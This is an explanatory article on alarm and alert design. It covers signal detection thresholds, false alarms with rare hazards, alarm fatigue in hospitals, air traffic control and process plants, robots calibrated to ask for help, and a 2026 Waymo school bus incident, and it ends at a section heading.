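Most detectors reduce their evidence to a single score that tends to be higher when a hazard is present. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, has names for the four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

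Scores vary from moment to moment because of rain, glare and electrical noise. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, in which the scores with a hazard and the scores without one form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The detector's sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change d′, but it does change the hit rate, which doctors call "sensitivity".

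The best threshold depends on how rare hazards are and how much each error costs. If p is the share of intervals that contain a hazard, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, then

β = (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_miss

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

Here β is how many times more likely a score must be with a hazard than without one to justify an alarm. The threshold c is the score that reaches this ratio, measured in standard deviations above the no-hazard average. The threshold rises when hazards are rarer and falls when missing one does more harm. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who face both conditions because bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster.

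### Ten hazards in 10,000 intervals

Suppose a detector monitors a robotaxi for 10,000 intervals, 10 of which contain a hazard. Its d′ is 3.29, so it can detect 95 per cent of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The designer can also raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 per cent.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (c) | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 58% |
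| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| False alarms | 500 | 10 |
| Missed hazards | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1.9% | 37% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 1,000 | 4,220 |

With the high threshold, the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value) is twenty times higher, but the detector misses four in ten hazards.

Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the two settings, because an alarm that never sounded would be correct in 99.9 per cent of intervals, more than either of them. Lynn and Barrett (2014) point out in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory* that the most accurate threshold and the most beneficial one differ when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

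If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives β = 999 × 1/1,000, or almost exactly 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the best threshold is d′/2, the low one. The low threshold remains the better of the two as long as a miss is more than about 132 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put the ratio lower than that for a hazard that could kill someone.

The formula assumes that operators answer every alarm, and in theory they should. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, show that answering an alarm is worthwhile when the chance that it is true (its predictive value), multiplied by the loss from a miss, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm. If the loss from a miss is a thousand times the loss from a false alarm, operators should answer any alarm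 with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. But people respond less often and more slowly when most alarms are false. In this example, if operators answer every alarm at the high threshold but fewer than 61 per cent at the low one, they will catch more hazards with the high threshold.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the detector and the person as a single two-stage system. They showed that the pair may outperform the person alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Tuning the detector by itself is therefore a mistake, because the goal is for the pair to perform well.

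### Why rare hazards produce false alarms

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that imperfect detection would cause some false alarms even if cars had cheap, reliable radar and good algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. Collisions are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones, and drivers dislike false warnings.

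Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

positive predictive value = H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate F has to fall to roughly the hit rate H times the probability p that an interval contains a hazard. F must therefore be just under one in a thousand if one interval in a thousand contains a hazard, and just under one in a million if one in a million does.

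Sensors have improved since 1997, but so have the cars, and this affects p. If better driving software halves the number of hazards in the example from 10 to 5 and the detector stays the same, the predictive value at the low threshold also halves, from 1.9 to 0.9 per cent, which makes the alarm less believable.

The argument is strongest if an alarm counts as true only when there is an actual collision. An operator may still want an alert about a child near the kerb who then stays on the pavement. Counting such cases as true raises the base rate, but some "true" alarms then need no action, and operators may come to treat them much like false ones. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, separates two causes of unnecessary alerts: a sensor error, and a real hazard that stops being a threat after the alert. Better sensors remove only the first kind. Waiting longer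 before alerting would remove more of the second, but the driver would have less time to react.

### Better detectors and second sensors

To keep catching 95 per cent of events while making half of its alarms true, a detector would need a d′ of about 4.75, up from 3.29. Some detectors come close. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions*, published in 2026, tested software that uses a wearable motion sensor to detect when someone is getting out of bed. Its results imply a d′ of about 4. The software caught 94 per cent of the relevant moments with 4 false alarms an hour at one threshold, and 87 per cent with 0.7 an hour at a much higher threshold. Even the lower rate would mean about 17 false alarms a day for each patient. The test used public recordings, so the rate could be different on a ward, where patients lie still for much of the day.

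A second sensor can do the same. If two equally good sensors make independent errors, adding their scores multiplies d′ by the square root of two. In the robotaxi example, d′ would rise to 4.65. The detector would keep its 95 per cent hit rate with only 13 false alarms, so about 42 per cent of alarms would be true. A cruder method, sounding the alarm only when both sensors pass the low threshold, gives 9 true alarms and 25 false ones.

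These gains shrink quickly when the errors are not independent. A plastic bag blowing across the road registers as a solid object on both a camera and a lidar, so the second sensor will often confirm the first one's mistake. Combining different types of sensors helps most when they make mistakes in different situations.

Process plants provide some evidence, but mainly about duplicate alarms. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) describes an analysis of a three-day alarm flood (more alarms than the operators could handle) in which two main alarms would have been enough. It also cites a method that cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80 per cent by modelling how faults lead to one another. Removing duplicates leaves operators with fewer alarms to handle, but it does not make the remaining alarms more likely to be true.

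### Alarms that show how likely a hazard is

A designer can also keep the low threshold and tell the operator which alarms to take seriously. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this approach, known as a likelihood alarm. Participants did a tracking task while checking a display of four numbers for a signal, and alerts from a simulated monitoring system showed how likely a signal was. These graded alerts could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily increasing the demands on their attention.

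Most of the later trials described here come from a laboratory in Berlin, where participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant and decided which containers of its product to repair. In a trial Wiczorek and Manzey reported in 2014, an ordinary alarm was right 43 per cent of the time, and people responded to it about 70 per cent of the time. A graded version split these alerts into red alarms, which were right in 88 per cent of cases, and yellow warnings, which were right in 29 per cent. People responded to 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the yellow warnings.

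The graded version cut needless repairs by about half. However, the figures imply that people using it repaired about 64 per cent of the faulty containers it flagged, against 70 per cent with the ordinary alarm. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found the same pattern in a direct test with 44 students. Versions with three and four levels, counting the green "all is well" light, both reduced needless repairs but not misses.

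With a four-level alarm, participants responded to all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings. They responded to only one of the 34 yellow warnings, treating yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold would work just as well.

*Do we really need more stages?*, a later experiment from the same laboratory, compared the two graded alarms with ordinary alarms set to a low or high threshold. At the high threshold, the alarm was right 69 per cent of the time, and people acted on practically every alarm. They missed fewer faults than people using any of the other three systems, even though their alarm failed to sound for about 7 of the 30 faults, compared with about one at the low threshold.

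This experiment is the best evidence against setting thresholds as low as possible, but its scoring limits what it can prove. Participants lost two points for a missed fault and two for a needless repair. Because the penalties were equal, responding to an alarm was the better choice only if the alarm was right more than half the time, so it was sensible to ignore one that was right 43 per cent of the time. Someone who hears an equally accurate alarm about a pedestrian might well respond every time. Participants also could not check an alarm, whereas a remote operator can look at the video. Finally, faults in the experiment were far more common than hazards are on a road.

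Evidence on graded alerts from other settings is mixed. In a 1991 experiment, people who had to tell friends from foes did better with four or eight alert levels than with an ordinary alarm, but no better with eight than with four. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from graded alerts.

For the robotaxi, the two thresholds would give about 16 red alarms, 37 per cent of them true, and about 493 amber warnings, less than 1 per cent of them true. If the amber warnings made a sound, operators would probably learn to ignore them, so only the red alarms would be useful and the rest would be noise. A silent mark on the video would be better for amber warnings, because an operator who is already looking can take it into account with little effort.

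### Waiting before sounding

Many false alarms last only a moment. When a reading hovers around the threshold, the alarm can switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. They deal with it using a delay, which requires the reading to stay past the threshold for some time; a filter, which smooths the reading; or a dead-band, which makes the alarm clear at a different level from the one that set it off. Process engineers often combine these and compare the resulting hits and false alarms.

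If errors in successive readings were independent, requiring two readings in a row would cut false alarms at the low threshold from 5 to 0.25 per cent, while hits would fall only from 95 to 90 per cent. In practice, a sensor that registers a shadow as a person will often do so again a moment later, so the real gain is smaller.

Hospital wards have tried delaying alerts from wearable monitors until a reading persists. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review, concluded that this can filter out brief deviations but may still leave staff with many technical alerts. It also concluded that risk scores may warn earlier, but that few of their warnings may be true. Some wards dropped the alarms and had nurses review trends at set times, which made checking the readings part of the nurses' scheduled work.

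The acceptable delay before an alarm depends on the hazard. A patient's slow decline or a robotaxi's falling tyre pressure allows a delay of many seconds. At 30 mph, a car covers 13 metres in one second, so a warning about something in its path must be immediate, and the car usually has to brake by itself anyway.

### Thresholds that follow the situation

Under the formula, the best threshold varies from place to place because p does. With a d′ of 3.29, the threshold should be 0.7 standard deviations higher on a road where hazards are ten times rarer than in the example. The false-alarm rate would fall from 5 to just under 1 per cent, and the hit rate from 95 to 83 per cent. Near a school at the end of the day, the threshold should be lower than in the example.

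Context also changes what counts as normal. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* counted 9,290 alarms in 1,246 hours of monitoring and found more of them in the morning and afternoon, probably because nurses were handling the patients. Ordinary use can similarly jolt a robotaxi, such as when a passenger slams a door.

Choosing the right rule is difficult. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated six rules for adjusting the alarm limits of patients recovering from surgery. Two detected more complications but multiplied the number of alarms, three reduced alarms but detected fewer complications, and only one reduced alarms without detecting fewer complications. According to *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a 2024 review, this rule lowered the limits for heart rate and breathing rate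 at night. A combination of rules raised the share of complications with an alarm in the previous 24 hours from 39 to 61 per cent, while alarms rose only from 0.49 to 0.59 per patient per day. That would be a large gain for few extra alarms, but it would probably be smaller with new patients, because the study had only 39 patients and the researchers chose the best of three settings for each rule using the same data.

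In another study, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants worked with default alarm limits and 15 with limits fitted to the patient's condition. The group with fitted limits had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

People set alarm thresholds poorly, even when they know the situation. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set an alarm's threshold in a simulated quality check. All of them knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of error. None of the groups reached the best setting, although those who also saw the alarm's predictive values came closest. In an earlier study they cite, people adjusted the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time. People also tend to move a threshold too little when hazards become rarer or more serious, a habit known as "sluggish beta". If operators get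 a slider, it should show how many true and false alarms to expect at each position.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can raise an alarm when it is unsure what to do, as well as when it detects a hazard in the outside world. Recent work has focused on making the robot's estimates of its own uncertainty reliable enough to trigger the alarm. A model is well calibrated if the actions it rates 80 per cent likely to be right turn out to be right about 80 per cent of the time.

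One common approach, conformal prediction, turns a model's raw confidence into a rule for asking. Ren and colleagues brought it to robots guided by language models in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). It works like this:

1. Researchers collect situations in which they know the right action, and record how much probability the model gives it.
2. They find the cut-off that the right action passes in, say, 90 per cent of those situations. Suppose it is 0.2.
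3. In a new situation, the robot lists every action with a probability above 0.2.
4. If the list contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

A robot will act if it scores "left drawer" at 0.85 and "right drawer" at 0.10, but ask for help if the scores are 0.65 and 0.30. If new situations resemble the earlier ones, the robot's list of possible actions will include the right one about 90 per cent of the time, even if the model is poor.

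The guarantee limits errors but not needless requests. A robot that listed every action and asked every time would satisfy it, but its operator would again be answering mostly unnecessary alarms. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calls this over-asking and traces it to poor calibration, which makes the lists too long. Its method has the model first estimate what the person wants, then how well each possible action fits that aim. In the paper's experiments, this improved calibration and reduced requests for help, while the lists still contained the right action at a high rate. The improvement is analogous to a higher d′ because the robot could ask less often without necessarily making more mistakes.

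Small error rates add up over a long task. If a robot takes 50 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, it will complete all of them correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed. Each run yields only one success or failure, so this method needs many runs. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a robot's movements. Related work on them includes *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *INSIGHT* (2025), which generates requests for help while the robot is working.

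A robot with well-calibrated confidence can use the rule for answering alarms to decide when to ask for help. It should ask whenever its chance of failure, multiplied by the harm of failing, exceeds the harm of interrupting someone. Software agents that request permission before acting face the same choice. But if a failure is a thousand times as bad as an interruption, the robot should ask at a failure risk of only 0.1 per cent, and calibration is hard to verify at that level because only about ten in 10,000 such actions would fail. The bed-exit detector, for example, looked well calibrated overall, but in the lowest tenth of its predictions, the average predicted probability was 0.05 per cent, while the events happened 0.09 per cent of the time.

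The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble those used for calibration. In unfamiliar situations, where operators most need the guarantee, a robot can be confidently wrong and never ask for help.

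## Why do people stop responding to alarms, and what restores the response?

People who receive many alarms that need no action tend to answer later ones slowly or not at all. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can be fatal when an ignored alarm is real. In June 2009, a train in Washington, DC, hit a stationary train that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect, and nine people died. The control centre's software produced alerts about faulty circuits, but dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 of them a week, or one every 75 seconds. Federal investigators concluded that this volume would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

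### Four mechanisms

"Desensitised" could describe any of four mechanisms, which make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | When people respond less | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many repeats of one signal, whether true or false | Fewer repeats, breaks, varied signals |
| Learned distrust | After false alarms, even if the detector has since improved | Better detection, and evidence that people can check |
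| Probability matching | As the share of true alarms falls | A higher share of true alarms, or alarms that show how likely a hazard is |
| Overload | When alarms arrive faster than people can handle them | Fewer alarms, clear priorities, more staff |

Habituation happens when a response fades as a stimulus is repeated. It can happen without any judgement about whether the alarm is true, and the response recovers after a rest or when the stimulus changes. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues studied habituation to the permission warnings people see when they install apps on their phones. Over three weeks, people heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

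Learned distrust is a belief about the alarm system. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984) by telling participants to expect an electric shock, calling it off, then threatening them again. They reacted with less fear the second time. Distrust can also spread from one alarm to another. Keller and Rice (2010) gave people two automated aids, one less reliable than the other, and people tended to treat both as a single system. An operator whose battery alarm is often wrong may therefore start to doubt a good collision alarm, and changing the sound of the alarms would do little about this.

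In probability matching, people respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) had 138 students do a manual task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Matching is a bad strategy when a miss could do serious harm. In the earlier example of a robotaxi that meets ten hazards, 1.9 per cent of alarms were true at the low threshold. An operator who answered only that share of alarms, chosen at random, would probably catch none of the hazards. At the high threshold, where 37 per cent of alarms were true, the same strategy would catch about two.

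True alarms can overload an operator just as false ones can. If each alarm takes two minutes to handle and one arrives every minute, the operator can deal with half of them at best. A more accurate detector reduces overload only if it produces fewer alarms.

The mechanisms often occur together, because a bad alarm repeats frequently, is usually false and takes up time. This makes it hard to tell from a drop in response alone which remedy to use.

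### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means trusting that all is well while it is silent. False alarms would presumably weaken compliance, and misses would weaken reliance. A robotaxi operator who stops complying is slow to look at the video after an alarm. One who stops relying on the alarm keeps checking the video during silence and has less time for other cars.

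In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated alarm. An alarm prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, whereas one prone to false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more. This is probably because false alarms are obvious and interrupt people, while many misses go unnoticed. The result doesn't mean that designers should always prefer misses, because misses in the experiment had no serious consequences, whereas failing to detect a pedestrian could be fatal.

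In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people do better without an aid if it is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. Reliability mattered most when people had other work to do, probably because they then depended more on the aid.

Later work suggests that 70 per cent reliability is not a general limit. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) tested alarms that missed some faults in a simulated flight task. Even the group whose alarm was 68.75 per cent reliable did better at monitoring than a group with no alarm, although these participants worked harder and did relatively worse on another task. But 68.75 per cent is only slightly below 70, and because the alarm's errors were all misses, the result doesn't show that an aid with many false alarms would help.

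The estimated 70 per cent threshold is also easy to misapply. When hazards are rare, a detector can be right in 95 per cent of intervals even though 98 per cent of its alarms are false, as in the robotaxi example. That detector passes the threshold, but its operators may well stop responding to its alarms. The threshold must also depend on how well people do without the aid, since one that is right 65 per cent of the time could still help someone who is otherwise guessing.

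### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals provide the most evidence from real work. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most were silent messages on the screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day.

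Four nurses with doctorates checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the recording leads, accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device quickly stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died.

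Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured responses in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015) by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Reviewers judged that 87 per cent of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The researchers measured how long nurses outside the room took to come in or look through a window after a potentially critical alarm.

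| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

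In intensive care, nurses' response times rose steadily as needless alarms increased. On the ward, the typical response time changed little, but the slowest responses became much slower. This pattern looks like alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. Nurses whose patients set off 80 alarms in two hours may respond more slowly because they are busier.

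The same group's larger study, published in 2017, weakens the simplest explanation, that needless alarms slow nurses' responses. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the study covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which needed action. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no clear link with response time. But nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more. Nurses took 5.5 minutes if the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment and 10.7 minutes otherwise. Response times also rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14.1 minutes in the eighth.

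The effect of having more patients suggests overload, while the effect of an earlier real alarm suggests that nurses respond according to how likely they think an alarm is to be real. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, so they were still listening. Habituation or ordinary tiredness could explain the slowdown over a shift. Long-term exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours, but a study that follows each nurse for a few hours can't show this.

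Nurses' reasons for not responding support the view that they were judging each alarm. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) concluded that nurses use details of the patient and situation to decide what to do. According to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), nurses did not respond to 67 per cent of alarms. Common reasons for not assessing a child further were that the child was moving about, had a history of false alarms, or had a parent or the medical team in the room. When nurses did respond, they decided that treatment was necessary only 7 per cent of the time. Ignoring an alarm can therefore be reasonable, but a nurse who is nearly always right may still miss a patient who needs help.

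Questionnaires add little to the evidence on why people stop responding to alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. We would expect a difference if exposure alone caused alarm fatigue, but the survey was small, and the worst-affected nurses may have cut their hours or left.

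### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts but don't seem to ignore the true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens and colleagues, analysed 495 real-world alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45 per cent were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts or that controllers there responded more slowly.

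The likely reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar. They often saw a conflict developing and changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When an alert did sound, they could check it against the radar, so a false one took little time to dismiss. The nurses in Philadelphia had to walk to the room to check, because their phones showed only the room number and the word "monitor".

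The controllers also had much better alerts. More than half were true, whereas 1 to 13 per cent of the hospital's patient alarms needed action. The study can't show which difference mattered more, or whether controllers would keep responding if 99 per cent of alerts were false.

The kind of false alarm may also matter. Lees and Lee (2007) tested collision warnings in a driving simulator and found that warnings with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust and compliance. Warnings about situations that looked risky but turned out to be harmless increased trust and did not reduce compliance. Similarly, two aircraft on converging courses are a visible reason for an alert even if they would have missed each other.

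A remote operator is in the same position as the controllers when watching the car that sends the alarm, but in the same position as the nurses when watching another car. Sending a few seconds of video with each alarm and marking the suspected hazard would make the alarm much easier to check. Operators could also see why a false alarm occurred, which may limit distrust. They could still be overloaded, because someone has to watch each clip.

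### Alarm floods in process plants

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. About five hours later, a pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

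In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant's engineers had given high priority to 87 per cent of the system's alarms, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and found that the displays also gave no clear overview of the plant. Nobody could have read all the alarms and also worked out where the liquid was going. Many of the alarms were true, so distrust was not the main problem.

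Three documents now guide alarm rates in process plants, and they give similar limits for a single operator. EEMUA 191 is a British guide first published in 1999, ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is an international standard based largely on ISA-18.2.

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | About 1 in 10 minutes (150 a day) | Very likely acceptable |
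| Normal running | About 2 in 10 minutes (300 a day) | The most an operator can manage |
| Normal running | More than 10 in 10 minutes | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably give up on the alarms |

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. Plants should spend less than 1 per cent of the time in a flood. At Milford Haven, there were about 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes.

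These limits are rough guides because they rest mainly on engineers' experience and surveys of plants. They also assume that every alarm needs a response that takes some time. At the San Francisco rate of 187 audible alarms per bed per day, an intensive care nurse with two patients would average about 2.6 alarms every 10 minutes, more than the limits recommend for a plant operator. A robotaxi fleet's average alarm rate may be acceptable, but a power cut that stops many cars at once could still flood its operators with alarms.

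### Reducing the number of alarms

The most direct remedy is to remove alarms that need no action. Process engineers review each alarm and ask what the operator should do when it sounds. If the answer is "nothing", they log the event instead. Whalen and colleagues (2014) similarly removed audible heart monitor alarms that staff usually left to clear by themselves on a ward at Boston Medical Center, and set the remaining ones to require a response. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week.

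A few sources often produce most of the alarms, so reviewing those first saves the most work. One of the San Francisco patients had a constantly irregular heartbeat and averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 beats a minute, and the hospital had set the upper limit at 130, although the manufacturer's default was 150. Nobody raised the limit or turned the repeated rhythm alarm into a silent message, although a nurse could have done both.

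Grouping replaces the alarms that follow from a single fault with one alarm for the cause. If a pump stops, the operator gets one alarm about the pump instead of separate alarms for low flow, low pressure and rising temperature. Suppression by plant state silences alarms for conditions that are normal in the current situation, such as low flow through a pump that someone has switched off. A robotaxi could similarly suppress its open-door alarm while picking up a passenger. Both methods can hide a real problem if the software misidentifies the cause or state, so the operator should still be able to see a list of suppressed alarms.

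A delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms that clear by themselves. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) observed 1,214 alarms in an intensive care unit and calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of those that staff ignored or that led to no useful action, and a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67 per cent of the lower-priority alarms about babies' oxygen levels cleared without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records could not show whether the babies had recovered unaided or a nurse had stepped in. If nurses were responding to many of these alarms, a delay would postpone their help.

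Fitting alarm limits to the patient gives mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies. In one, changing the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 per cent cut needless alarms by up to 43 per cent. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff adjusted the limits. A meta-analysis cited in the review found that such programmes had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

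### Training and reminders

Other programmes try to change how staff respond. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 39 to 47 per cent after they received a manual. Nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half of the alarms without dealing with the cause. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that a standard training session was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue, even when combined with new default settings.

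Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, tried a simpler method in a hospital in Istanbul. They put a laminated card under each monitor in one intensive care unit to remind nurses to check the settings and identify the type of alarm. After 15 days, average response times had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Nurses in three other units did not improve.

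The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers assigned whole units non-randomly. Something else about the one unit that used the cards could explain the change, as could the occasional reminders from charge nurses. In the comparison units, the average response time to medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds both before and after, with exactly the same spread, which is very unlikely if the researchers measured the two periods separately. The study also ended after 15 days, too soon to know whether nurses would eventually stop noticing the card as well.

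Training is most useful when people don't know what an alarm means or how to change its limits. It doesn't make the alarms themselves more accurate, and it can make matters worse if it persuades overloaded staff to leave more important work to answer every alarm. The same applies when software agents tire people by asking for permission too often.

### Did fewer alarms mean fewer people harmed?

Patients have died after staff missed or silenced alarms. In one case that US regulators investigated in 2010, a hospital patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. But cases like this don't show how many deaths a quieter ward would prevent.

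Few studies have tested whether reducing alarms makes patients safer. Ferreira and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed rarely measured what happened to patients, and they warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of greater safety. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications and also found the effect on safety uncertain. They found no proof that combining several remedies works better than using one. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reported good results among anaesthesia staff at one hospital, but called for further work to measure patients' outcomes.

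The Boston team reported no harm from missed heart problems after cutting alarms by 89 per cent. This is reassuring, but a short trial on one ward could easily miss a rare harm. In San Francisco, only six of 461 patients had an alarm for ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to need treatment. A hospital would need many such patients to learn whether removing alarms prevents deaths or occasionally causes one.

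Companies that run fleets could collect better evidence, because their vehicles record the alarm, the operator's response and what happened next. They could introduce a system with fewer alarms at some control centres before others, and compare crashes and near misses as well as alarm counts. They would also need to check the recordings for hazards that no longer set off an alarm, since the new system would otherwise look safer just because it reported fewer hazards.

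## What should an alert say, and how urgent should it seem?

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

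NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives these facts but no probable cause. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, warned against guessing the cause before the investigators finish, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has not said what was on this operator's screen, though the newsletter Changing Lanes says that Waymo's operators view camera feeds and sensor data. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the operator replied, so the traffic gave little sign that anyone had to stop.

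Waymo already knew that its cars sometimes passed school buses. Its December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off because the software concluded they were in the bus's way. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The filing does not mention remote assistance, so a wrong answer from an operator may be a separate cause of the same violation. On 9 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator began to review whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after the update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

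### The question as a design

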